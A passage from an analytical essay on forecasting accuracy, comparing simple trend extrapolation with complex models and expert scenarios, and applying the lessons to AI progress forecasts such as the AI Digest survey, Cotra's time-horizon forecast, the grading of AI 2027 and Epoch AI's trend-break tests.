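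Combining helps because different methods make partly different mistakes, which cancel in the average. If k forecasts are unbiased, with the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging four forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by about 21%. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 4%, because the forecasts mostly make the same errors.

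Machine learning won the 2020 M5 competition outright. Entrants forecast 28 days of sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with totals such as each store's food sales, for 42,840 series in all. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner, a South Korean undergraduate, beat the best simple benchmark by 22.4%. He built 220 models and averaged six of them for each product in each store.

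All the leading teams trained their models on many products at once, which the organisers call cross-learning. One product's sales history may contain only a few holidays, but thousands of histories together show fairly well how a holiday affects sales. The organisers also supplied information about causes of changes in sales, such as prices and special events, and the five winning teams used it. Among the benchmarks, adding promotions and events made exponential smoothing 6% more accurate and a Box-Jenkins model 13% more accurate.

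However, the conditions were unusually favourable to complex models. The data covered up to 1,941 days of sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, or as many as 59 million daily figures. Retailers also know their prices and the dates of public holidays in advance, whereas someone modelling AI progress has to forecast investment before using it to forecast anything else.

Even with all that data, only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, and more than half did worse than a forecast that repeated the last day's sales. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but, with no reliable way to tell which of their models was best, chose a different one as their final entry.

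Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the winning method was more accurate than the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series. Its large overall margin came mostly from store and state totals. The top 50 teams improved on the benchmark by 40% for total sales but by only about 3% for single products. Kolassa also doubts that better forecasts for single products save much money. If a shop has an empty shelf and can order only in packs of eight, it will order one pack whether the forecast is four or six.

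More data explains much of the change since 1979, but probably not all of it. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos ran the method that came second in M4 on the series from M1 and M3, and it beat the older methods on almost every measure. But a simple average of exponential smoothing and a Box-Jenkins model came close to it on one of the three measures and took much less work.

### A review that favours simplicity

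Green and Armstrong (2015) were much more critical of complexity in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers, and the simple method was more accurate than the complex one, or about as accurate, in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

The authors' choices had a large influence on that result. They counted a method as simple if the people who use the forecast could understand it, however many variables it had, and they judged for themselves which methods qualified. By this definition, averages of many forecasts and damped trends are simple, while Bayesian methods are complex. They asked other researchers for studies in favour of complexity but rejected most of the suggestions because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables.

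Green and Armstrong looked hardest for studies that contradicted them, published their ratings and asked the researchers they cited to check their summaries. Two researchers still disagreed with how the review interpreted their study on neural networks. Green and Armstrong call their own assessments crude, and Armstrong had been criticising complex methods since the 1970s. Many of their comparisons also come from the first three Makridakis competitions, so the review is only partly independent evidence, and it came out before M4 and M5. The 27% is probably too high as a general estimate.

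The individual cases are more helpful than the average. One concerns nine regression models of US presidential elections, which together used 27 variables. A model that gave all 27 equal weight had errors 29% lower than the best of the nine. Adding causes therefore improved the forecast, as long as their weights were not estimated from a small number of elections. In another case, researchers used 34 past broadcasts to predict television audiences for sporting events. A regression with one variable had errors 37% lower than two regressions that used more.

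These cases suggest that a forecast's accuracy depends more on how many quantities have to be estimated from scarce data than on how many causes the model includes. This is a problem for the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which had nearly as many parameters as data points, but less of one for a forecaster who lists ten reasons for faster or slower progress and weights them equally.

### Experts and their scenarios

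Sales figures are poor evidence about wars, elections and treaties, which many AI scenarios include. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting about 29,000 predictions on such subjects from 284 experts. They predicted, for example, whether multi-ethnic states would hold together and how fast emerging markets would grow. The experts struggled to beat even simple statistical models, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

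The study found that experts' unaided judgement did worse than simple methods. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more complex statistical models also beat the experts, so the result doesn't show that simplicity is better, although people often cite it that way.

The result also depends on how far ahead people forecast. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that about five years ahead, hardly anyone does much better than chance, and those who do are no more accurate than simple extrapolation. Over shorter periods, some people are clearly more skilled than others. In a later tournament, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. A planner could reasonably ask superforecasters whether a law on AI testing will pass next year, but should expect much less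 accurate answers about 2030.

Tetlock also tested whether scenarios improve experts' judgement and found that they can make it worse. In one exercise, experts on Canada worked through detailed accounts of how the country might break up or hold together. Imagining each future made it seem more likely, and the experts raised their probabilities so much that those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view, and who usually forecast better than the rest, were the most susceptible.

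Someone who gives 50% to a treaty on AI, 40% to an open race between governments and 30% to neither has made the same mistake. The remedy is to adjust the numbers after the exercise so that they add up to 100%, but this does not show which numbers the stories inflated most.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect in people who forecast for a living. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts and many of them users of scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

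The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, although adding a detail can never make a story more probable. The average probability given to a 30% fall in American oil consumption rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The experiment also can't show which group's estimate was further from the truth. Perhaps the story made people too confident, or perhaps it helped by reminding them of the most plausible way for a suspension to happen, which those who saw the short version had overlooked. Under either explanation, it makes sense to estimate the chance of the general event separately and never give a higher chance to a story that includes it.

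There is better evidence for having people act scenarios out. Green gave people short descriptions of eight real conflicts and had them play the parties. Their decisions predicted the real ones with 47% less error than forecasts by experts in game theory. In a related study of nine conflicts, people who only thought hard about the roles did little better than guessing, while acting them out reduced the error by 41%. Green ran these studies and promotes the method, and the sample of conflicts is small. Even so, the results lend some support to the tabletop exercises that *AI 2027* used for its politics.

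### The falling cost of solar power

Energy forecasts are the closest parallel to forecasts of AI progress, because they also concern how fast a technology improves. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections from nine teams that built large models of the energy system and the economy. Each projection was for the yearly fall in the investment cost of solar power between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6%, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

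The last column of the table shows the effect of each rate over ten years. The trend rate is Way and colleagues' rough long-run figure for solar power, wind and batteries.

| Rate | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of the 2010 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

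The average projection was almost four times too high by 2020. The trend was also too high, by a factor of about 1.8, which slightly understates its error because the long-run figure includes years after 2010.

The models didn't fail simply because they were complex. Many of them contained a sound rule for costs, called Wright's law, under which the cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles:

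c = c₀ (x/x₀)^(−w).

Here x is total production so far, c₀ the cost when production stood at x₀, and w a measure of how fast costs fall. The modellers then added limits by hand: floors below which costs could never fall, and caps on how quickly anyone could build solar plants, partly to stop the models from switching to solar power implausibly fast. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and real costs fell below several of them. All these limits pushed the projections in the same direction.

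Some modellers would say their numbers were projections under stated assumptions, not forecasts. That is a fair defence of the teams, but it doesn't help a government that used the numbers to plan. The same kind of model also did better on established technologies such as fossil fuels.

Wright's law is a small causal model, so comparing it with a plain trend line tests whether adding one cause improves forecasts. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and if the doublings slow to one every four years, it falls by about 5.4%. A plain trend line can't account for such a slowdown. In hindcasts, though, the two methods have been about equally accurate, because production usually grew steadily for decades. Some of these tests even gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual later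 production figures, which a forecaster would have had to guess. The main benefit of Wright's law is that planners can use it to estimate how costs would change if governments built more.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' and both rules' forecasts from various past years with the real 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The rules' forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also narrower than the rules'.

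CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers one period and a group of related technologies. The six technologies benefit from the same policies, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to six. The experts may also have had social reasons for caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, as solar power's did.

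Experts may be better at answering questions about a technology than at predicting its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each customer. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

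### When extrapolation fails

Trend lines have also missed badly in the other direction. Nuclear power grew in the 1970s about as fast as wind and solar power have grown in recent decades. At wind power's growth rate of 23% a year, a forecaster who extended the trend for 20 years would have projected a 63-fold increase in nuclear power. Instead, its growth levelled off. Thomas Malthus made a famous mistake of this kind in 1798, when he predicted mass starvation because population was growing exponentially while food production was growing only linearly. Food became abundant, and population growth later slowed in the richer countries.

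One difference between these failures and the successes is that the failures projected quantities, nuclear output and population, which eventually run into limits such as total demand. The successful hindcasts, including Farmer and Lafond's, projected costs, which can keep falling for much longer. Solar and wind power also became cheaper as they spread, which gave buyers more reason to keep buying, while nuclear power became more expensive.

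Falling costs can also hit limits. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency, and notes that technologies may improve at different rates as they mature. Solar panel prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, one of the raw materials, had become far more expensive.

Most technologies never improve steadily. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and the cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. The good record of trend lines therefore applies only to a minority of technologies.

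A trend is therefore safer to extend when it has a long, steady record, measures something that is not close to a limit, and has causes that seem likely to last. The trend in solar costs met all three conditions in 2010, but costs then fell faster than the trend implied. Meeting the conditions may reduce the chance of a collapse like nuclear power's, but a projection can still be wrong by a large amount.

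### How much of this applies to AI

The M5 result applies least well to AI. Its teams forecast 28 days from more than five years of data, which is like using all the AI data since 2019 to forecast the next five weeks. A planner forecasting AI to 2030 looks ahead more than half as far as the data go back. There are also only a few dozen leading AI models, compared with the thousands of Walmart products in M5.

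Cross-learning only partly makes up for this shortage. Ho and colleagues estimated AI capability from many benchmarks at once, which helps establish how capable each model is. But it adds little evidence about how long the trend will last, because all the benchmarks cover the same few years and the same companies.

The early competitions are a better guide for projections of about a year. They used short, separate series and forecasts up to 18 months ahead, and methods with few parameters to estimate did better. But most of the series were ordinary economic statistics, and few grew fast enough to double twice a year.

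Tetlock's comparison applies mainly to the politics in AI scenarios, such as whether governments will sign a treaty. His experts were not forecasting a measured technical trend, so their failure is not strong evidence against a specialist who predicts next year's time horizon. The experiments on scenarios and stories apply more directly, because they concern how people judge probabilities, and readers of *AI 2027* make the same kind of judgement. Before reading it, planners could write down the chance that AI automates AI research by 2028, and afterwards change the number only for a reason they found in the story.

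The energy results need the most care because they look so similar to the AI case. A dollar per watt means the same thing in every year of the solar data, apart from inflation. But METR and Epoch AI have both revised their measures, so an AI forecast can miss because the measure changed, even if progress did not. Error ranges taken from cost data don't include this source of error, so they are best treated as a minimum for AI.

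AI is more like a young technology such as the electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water, than like solar power. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on electrolysers, the forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and erratic, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this. *The structure of technological learning* adds that different reasonable models of electrolyser costs can give very different projections even when they use the same learning rate. This is a reason to forecast AI with several simple models and report how far apart their projections are, rather than use one elaborate model with a narrow range.

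Averaging those models should help somewhat, as it did in every Makridakis competition. But forecasters who all start from METR's measurements will make many of the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, an average of 100 such forecasts is only about 5% more accurate than one of them. A planner would therefore gain more from a single forecast that used different data.

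## How projections and scenarios of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI have a much shorter record than forecasts of solar costs or grocery sales, and most of the ones that anyone has checked concern 2025 and 2026. It helps to compare each forecast with a straight-line projection from the data available at the time, to see whether the forecaster did any better.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

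The website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, later analysed the answers of 421 forecasters.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
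| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

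The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median after it was about 10% too high. OpenAI also measured the 24% itself, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests put o3 nearer 19%. The RE-Bench forecast looks almost perfect too, but the result rests on one model's scores on only five of the seven problems.

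The SWE-bench error was larger than it looks in percentage points, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. Comparing odds, p/(1 − p), is fairer. The forecast of 88% is equivalent to odds of 7.3 to 1 and the actual score of 80.9% to odds of 4.2 to 1, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. The OSWorld forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8, and the Cybench forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8.

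A straight-line projection would have been useless for FrontierMath because the benchmark had only two record scores, about a month apart, and a line through them passes 100% within four months. Forecasters who relied on judgement did far better, although judgement did not always help. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score clearly above 50%, and now thinks he read too much into o3.

On the other benchmarks, forecasters' explanations suggest that using trends would have helped. Those who predicted between 0.9 and 1.2 on RE-Bench tended to reason from past rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range. On Cybench, many stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend. They also thought that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench, some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, and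 forecast scores close to 90%. But only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so this is weak evidence about the other forecasters.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened), is

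(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three events are too few to show that the forecasters were bad, and OpenAI both defines and applies these ratings. In the biology forecast, which proved mistaken, many forecasters doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, but the rating would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake in another study, drastically underestimating how much AI would help.

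No trend line existed for any of these ratings, so a planner who needs such a forecast has to rely on judgement, despite its poor record here.

About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

### The missed growth in revenue

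The median forecast for annualized revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion, which was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting point, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion.

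The stale figure therefore explains roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. Some forecasters might also have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year. That probably made little difference, because the survey's starting figures were annualized, so anyone who multiplied them would have got an annualized answer. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, only two clearly used the wrong definition.

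The rest of the error came from the growth rate. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion.

A line for each company would have come closer. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Extending that rate for Anthropic, and tripling OpenAI's revenue, gives

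5.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = $25.5 billion,

which is only 16% too low. When two companies grow at different steady rates, the faster one makes up more of the total each year, so the total speeds up even though neither company does. A forecaster who applies one past rate to the total will miss this. The calculation does benefit from hindsight. Many people would have expected Anthropic's growth to slow as it got bigger, and the AI Futures Project still expects that.

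The forecast about public concern, by contrast, was too high. The share of Americans who named technology as the top problem had barely moved, yet the median forecaster expected it to more than quadruple. Some expected job losses and safety worries to cause a jump. Repeating the old figure of 0.45% would have given an error about one-eighth as large.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

METR's time horizons allow a better test of straight lines, because the series is longer. In early 2025 a forecaster could have started from o1, with a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, and used either of METR's two doubling times, 7 months for the whole series or 4 months for the latest models. By late November 2025, eleven and a half months later, these give

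40 × 2^(11.5/7) ≈ 125 minutes and 40 × 2^(11.5/4) ≈ 293 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its horizon as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The line based on recent models almost exactly matched the measured value, while the line based on the whole series gave less than half of it. Following the advice from Armstrong and colleagues to use the longest relevant series would have led to the worse forecast. The near-perfect match is partly luck because the range is so wide, but the forecast from the whole series falls below even that range.

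In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had written the biological anchors report, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She revisits this forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The trend since 2019 pointed to just under 20 hours, so her median was close to that slower trend, even though the faster trend had done so well two months earlier.

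Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The two doubling times imply time horizons of about 6.4 and 7.7 hours for that date. METR estimated about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66.

Both lines fall within that range, which also overlaps with the range for Opus 4.5, so the jump from 5 to 12 hours is weak evidence that growth had sped up. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy.

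Cotra had other reasons to think her forecast was too low. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

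Starting from 12 hours, METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give about 35, 60 and 128 hours after ten months. Cotra's revised guess is therefore close to the projection with the fastest doubling time, which was fitted to the shortest period. A forecaster who kept the original doubling time and updated only the starting point would have raised their forecast from just under 20 hours to about 35.

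*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it is not possible to say clearly who was right. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about readings above 16 hours. Metavert found no later entry in METR's log when it checked on 6 October. METR doesn't measure every model, and in May it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

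The November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But the update used an enlarged set of tasks, so a horizon from it would not measure quite what Cotra forecast. Her January median was very probably too low, but the old suite cannot show whether the right answer on its tasks is 35 hours or 128.

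### Two gradings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenario, AI 2027, in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had projected.

They calculated the pace by comparing how far each quantity had moved in reality with how far it had moved in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. In the scenario, a leading company reached $500 billion in June. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the pace was roughly a third of the scenario's.

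The overall figure depends on how one averages the results. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, and these were mostly on schedule. The authors instead averaged within each subject and then across subjects, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the details. They didn't want computing power to dominate the score because they thought the main uncertainty was what a given amount of it can achieve. This is sensible, and it is reassuring that they preferred a method that gave their scenario a lower score.

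The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That was less than a fifth of the predicted gain, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The AI Digest forecasters also overestimated progress on that benchmark.

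Coding time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. The same measurements can therefore count as a success or a clear miss, depending on which curve one treats as the forecast.

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents for everyday errands appeared but did not catch on widely, while coding agents did. One exception was the race between the top American companies. The authors now put the gap at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

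Kokotajlo and Lifland also used this pace to estimate dates. If the scenario places an event G months after publication and real progress runs at p times the scenario's pace, the event happens after G/p months. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. With p = 0.65, this becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation applies one average pace to everything, which is a bold assumption because individual items ranged from a fifth of the predicted progress to more than was predicted.

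The August grading gave a range of 70 to 90%, and the authors used 75% in their calculations. The increase from 65 to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had also changed what they graded. They had dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench had been one of the worst, so dropping these alone would tend to raise the average. They had also begun to grade the help from public AI models separately from the help that companies get from their internal ones.

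The authors had reservations about two items, one of which was public concern about AI. This was their largest error, and it was also a large error in the AI Digest survey. They suspect they chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the poll they used shows no change.

The other item was uplift, measured here for research on AI software and not just for coding. After publishing the scenario, the authors lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. They estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was only about where they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. Much of the shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting point, and the AI Futures Project conceded in a reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. For a planner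 it is still an error, because the starting point was part of the forecast.

The scenario did worse on politics in 2026. Its account of coding automation early in the year matched events well, but it depicted China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-year, and the authors have seen no sign of this. That fits Nardo's finding that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was better on technology than on politics.

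Within three months of the August grading, the assessment of uplift had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Few people had expected this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

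If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled since October 2025, a straight-line projection of the earlier trend would also have missed the acceleration, capturing only about half of the gain. The evidence for a doubling depends on internal models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

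Lifland's own forecasts show how quickly such verdicts can change. In 2025 his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected an even more capable system, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

### The forecasts beside simple baselines

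The table compares the main cases with a straight-line projection, or with a no-change forecast where the quantity had no clear trend. The baselines are calculated from the figures above.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Simple baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | Over 100% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest: revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $19 billion, or $25.5 billion with a line per company | $30.4 billion |
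| AI Digest: public concern, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.45% (no change) | 0.625% |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 72% (no change) | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $16.5 billion | About $20 billion |
| Cotra: longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Just under 20 hours, or 48 at the faster rate | 12 hours by February; no reliable reading above 16 |

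The baselines beat the forecasters on combined revenue, public concern and SWE-bench, but lost to them on FrontierMath and OpenAI's revenue. When growth was fast, the baseline with the higher recent rate did better. This pattern held in 2025, but a forecaster who always chose the highest recent rate would be badly wrong the first time growth slowed.

### Few outcomes and a narrow group of forecasters

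Six rows are less evidence than they seem, because the outcomes are connected. A good year for coding models raises SWE-bench scores, time horizons and revenue together. If n outcomes have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The survey had seven numerical questions. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.75 independent questions, and with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth about three. The true correlation is unknown, though the errors went in both directions, which suggests that it isn't extremely high. Having 421 forecasters doesn't help with this, since they all faced the same seven outcomes.

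The forecasters were also self-selected. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of the 73% who reported some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They probably expected faster AI progress than almost any other group, yet they still underestimated revenue by half. Their record is weak evidence of how economists or civil servants would have done.

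Within the group, people who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly higher than those who expected them by then, but the difference was well within chance. A good score for 2025 is little reason to trust a person's date for AGI, because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think those gains reveal little about when AI will replace human workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that forecasts which hold up on benchmarks have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real research.

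The cases also involve some of the same people. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, and Lifland helped with Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. Most of these forecasters graded their own forecasts, and people whose forecasts failed completely have less reason to publish their grades.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has kept a full public record of them. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. An author can raise this rate by making safer predictions, so comparing it with a trend line, or even with chance, requires knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

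A year or two of results also can't distinguish between forecasts that agree at first and diverge later. The *AI 2027* timelines model has an accelerating curve that starts with a 4.5-month doubling. Over the eleven and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.5, that curve gives 2.8 doublings, while a constant 4-month doubling time gives 2.9. By December 2026 the accelerating curve is ahead by a factor of about 2.3, far less than the uncertainty in METR's reading for Opus 4.6. By December 2027 it is ahead by a factor of almost 80.

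## When a trend changes slope

A straight line and an accelerating curve can match for a year and then differ by a factor of 80, so a planner needs some idea of how often AI trends break and how soon anyone would notice. A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope or level. The data since 2023 contain one fairly well-established break and possibly a second, in 2026.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

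Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Others curved upwards, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

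Because flexible curves can overfit, the researchers ranked all eight curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released by June 2024 and measured its error over the next six months. They then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the error again, until they reached the end of the data. Forecasters call this expanding-window validation.

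Two separate lines fitted best on three of the four measures, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising roughly two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best. Developers may not have trained their models to work under that benchmark's tight restrictions. The test could also easily have missed a break, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

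The best fit was two straight lines, which implies that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady, faster rate. A hyperbola would imply that progress keeps speeding up. A planner who accepts the two-line fit can keep projecting a straight line at the newer rate. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test does not rule out continued acceleration.

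A forecaster could not have chosen this fit in June 2024, before the break, because there was no second group of models to draw a line through until OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated the two slopes at 6 and 14 ECI points a year. Extended to June 2026, the slower line reaches about 144, but the best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5.

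Even after the break, the new slope took time to settle. These are the slopes of lines fitted to Epoch AI's scores for the record-setting reasoning models released by each date.

| Data up to | Record models | Slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 4 | 16 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 13 |
| June 2026 | 13 | 14 |

A forecaster who spotted the break at once and trusted the first two models would have projected a score of about 177 for June 2026, nearly as far from the truth as someone who missed the break. (The table uses scores as they stood in September 2026, which are probably better than those a forecaster had at the time.)

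The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Around the same time, developers began to use more computing power when running their models, and more reinforcement learning when training them. Epoch AI dated the start of the faster trend to early 2024, months before the first reasoning model, as Todd recalls in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

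### S-curves through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from METR's time horizons. The Wharton team fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, had already passed on 6 June 2025. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes the team's prediction that the trend would flatten.

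They also fitted a more complex model, in which the time horizon depends on a base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's projections are close to those of METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

The reasoning behind it is sensible. If ability is a product of several S-curves σ(x − iα), one for each technology i, where x is time and α the gap between one technology's inflection and the next, then the growth rate of the whole is

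Σᵢ [1 − σ(x − iα)].

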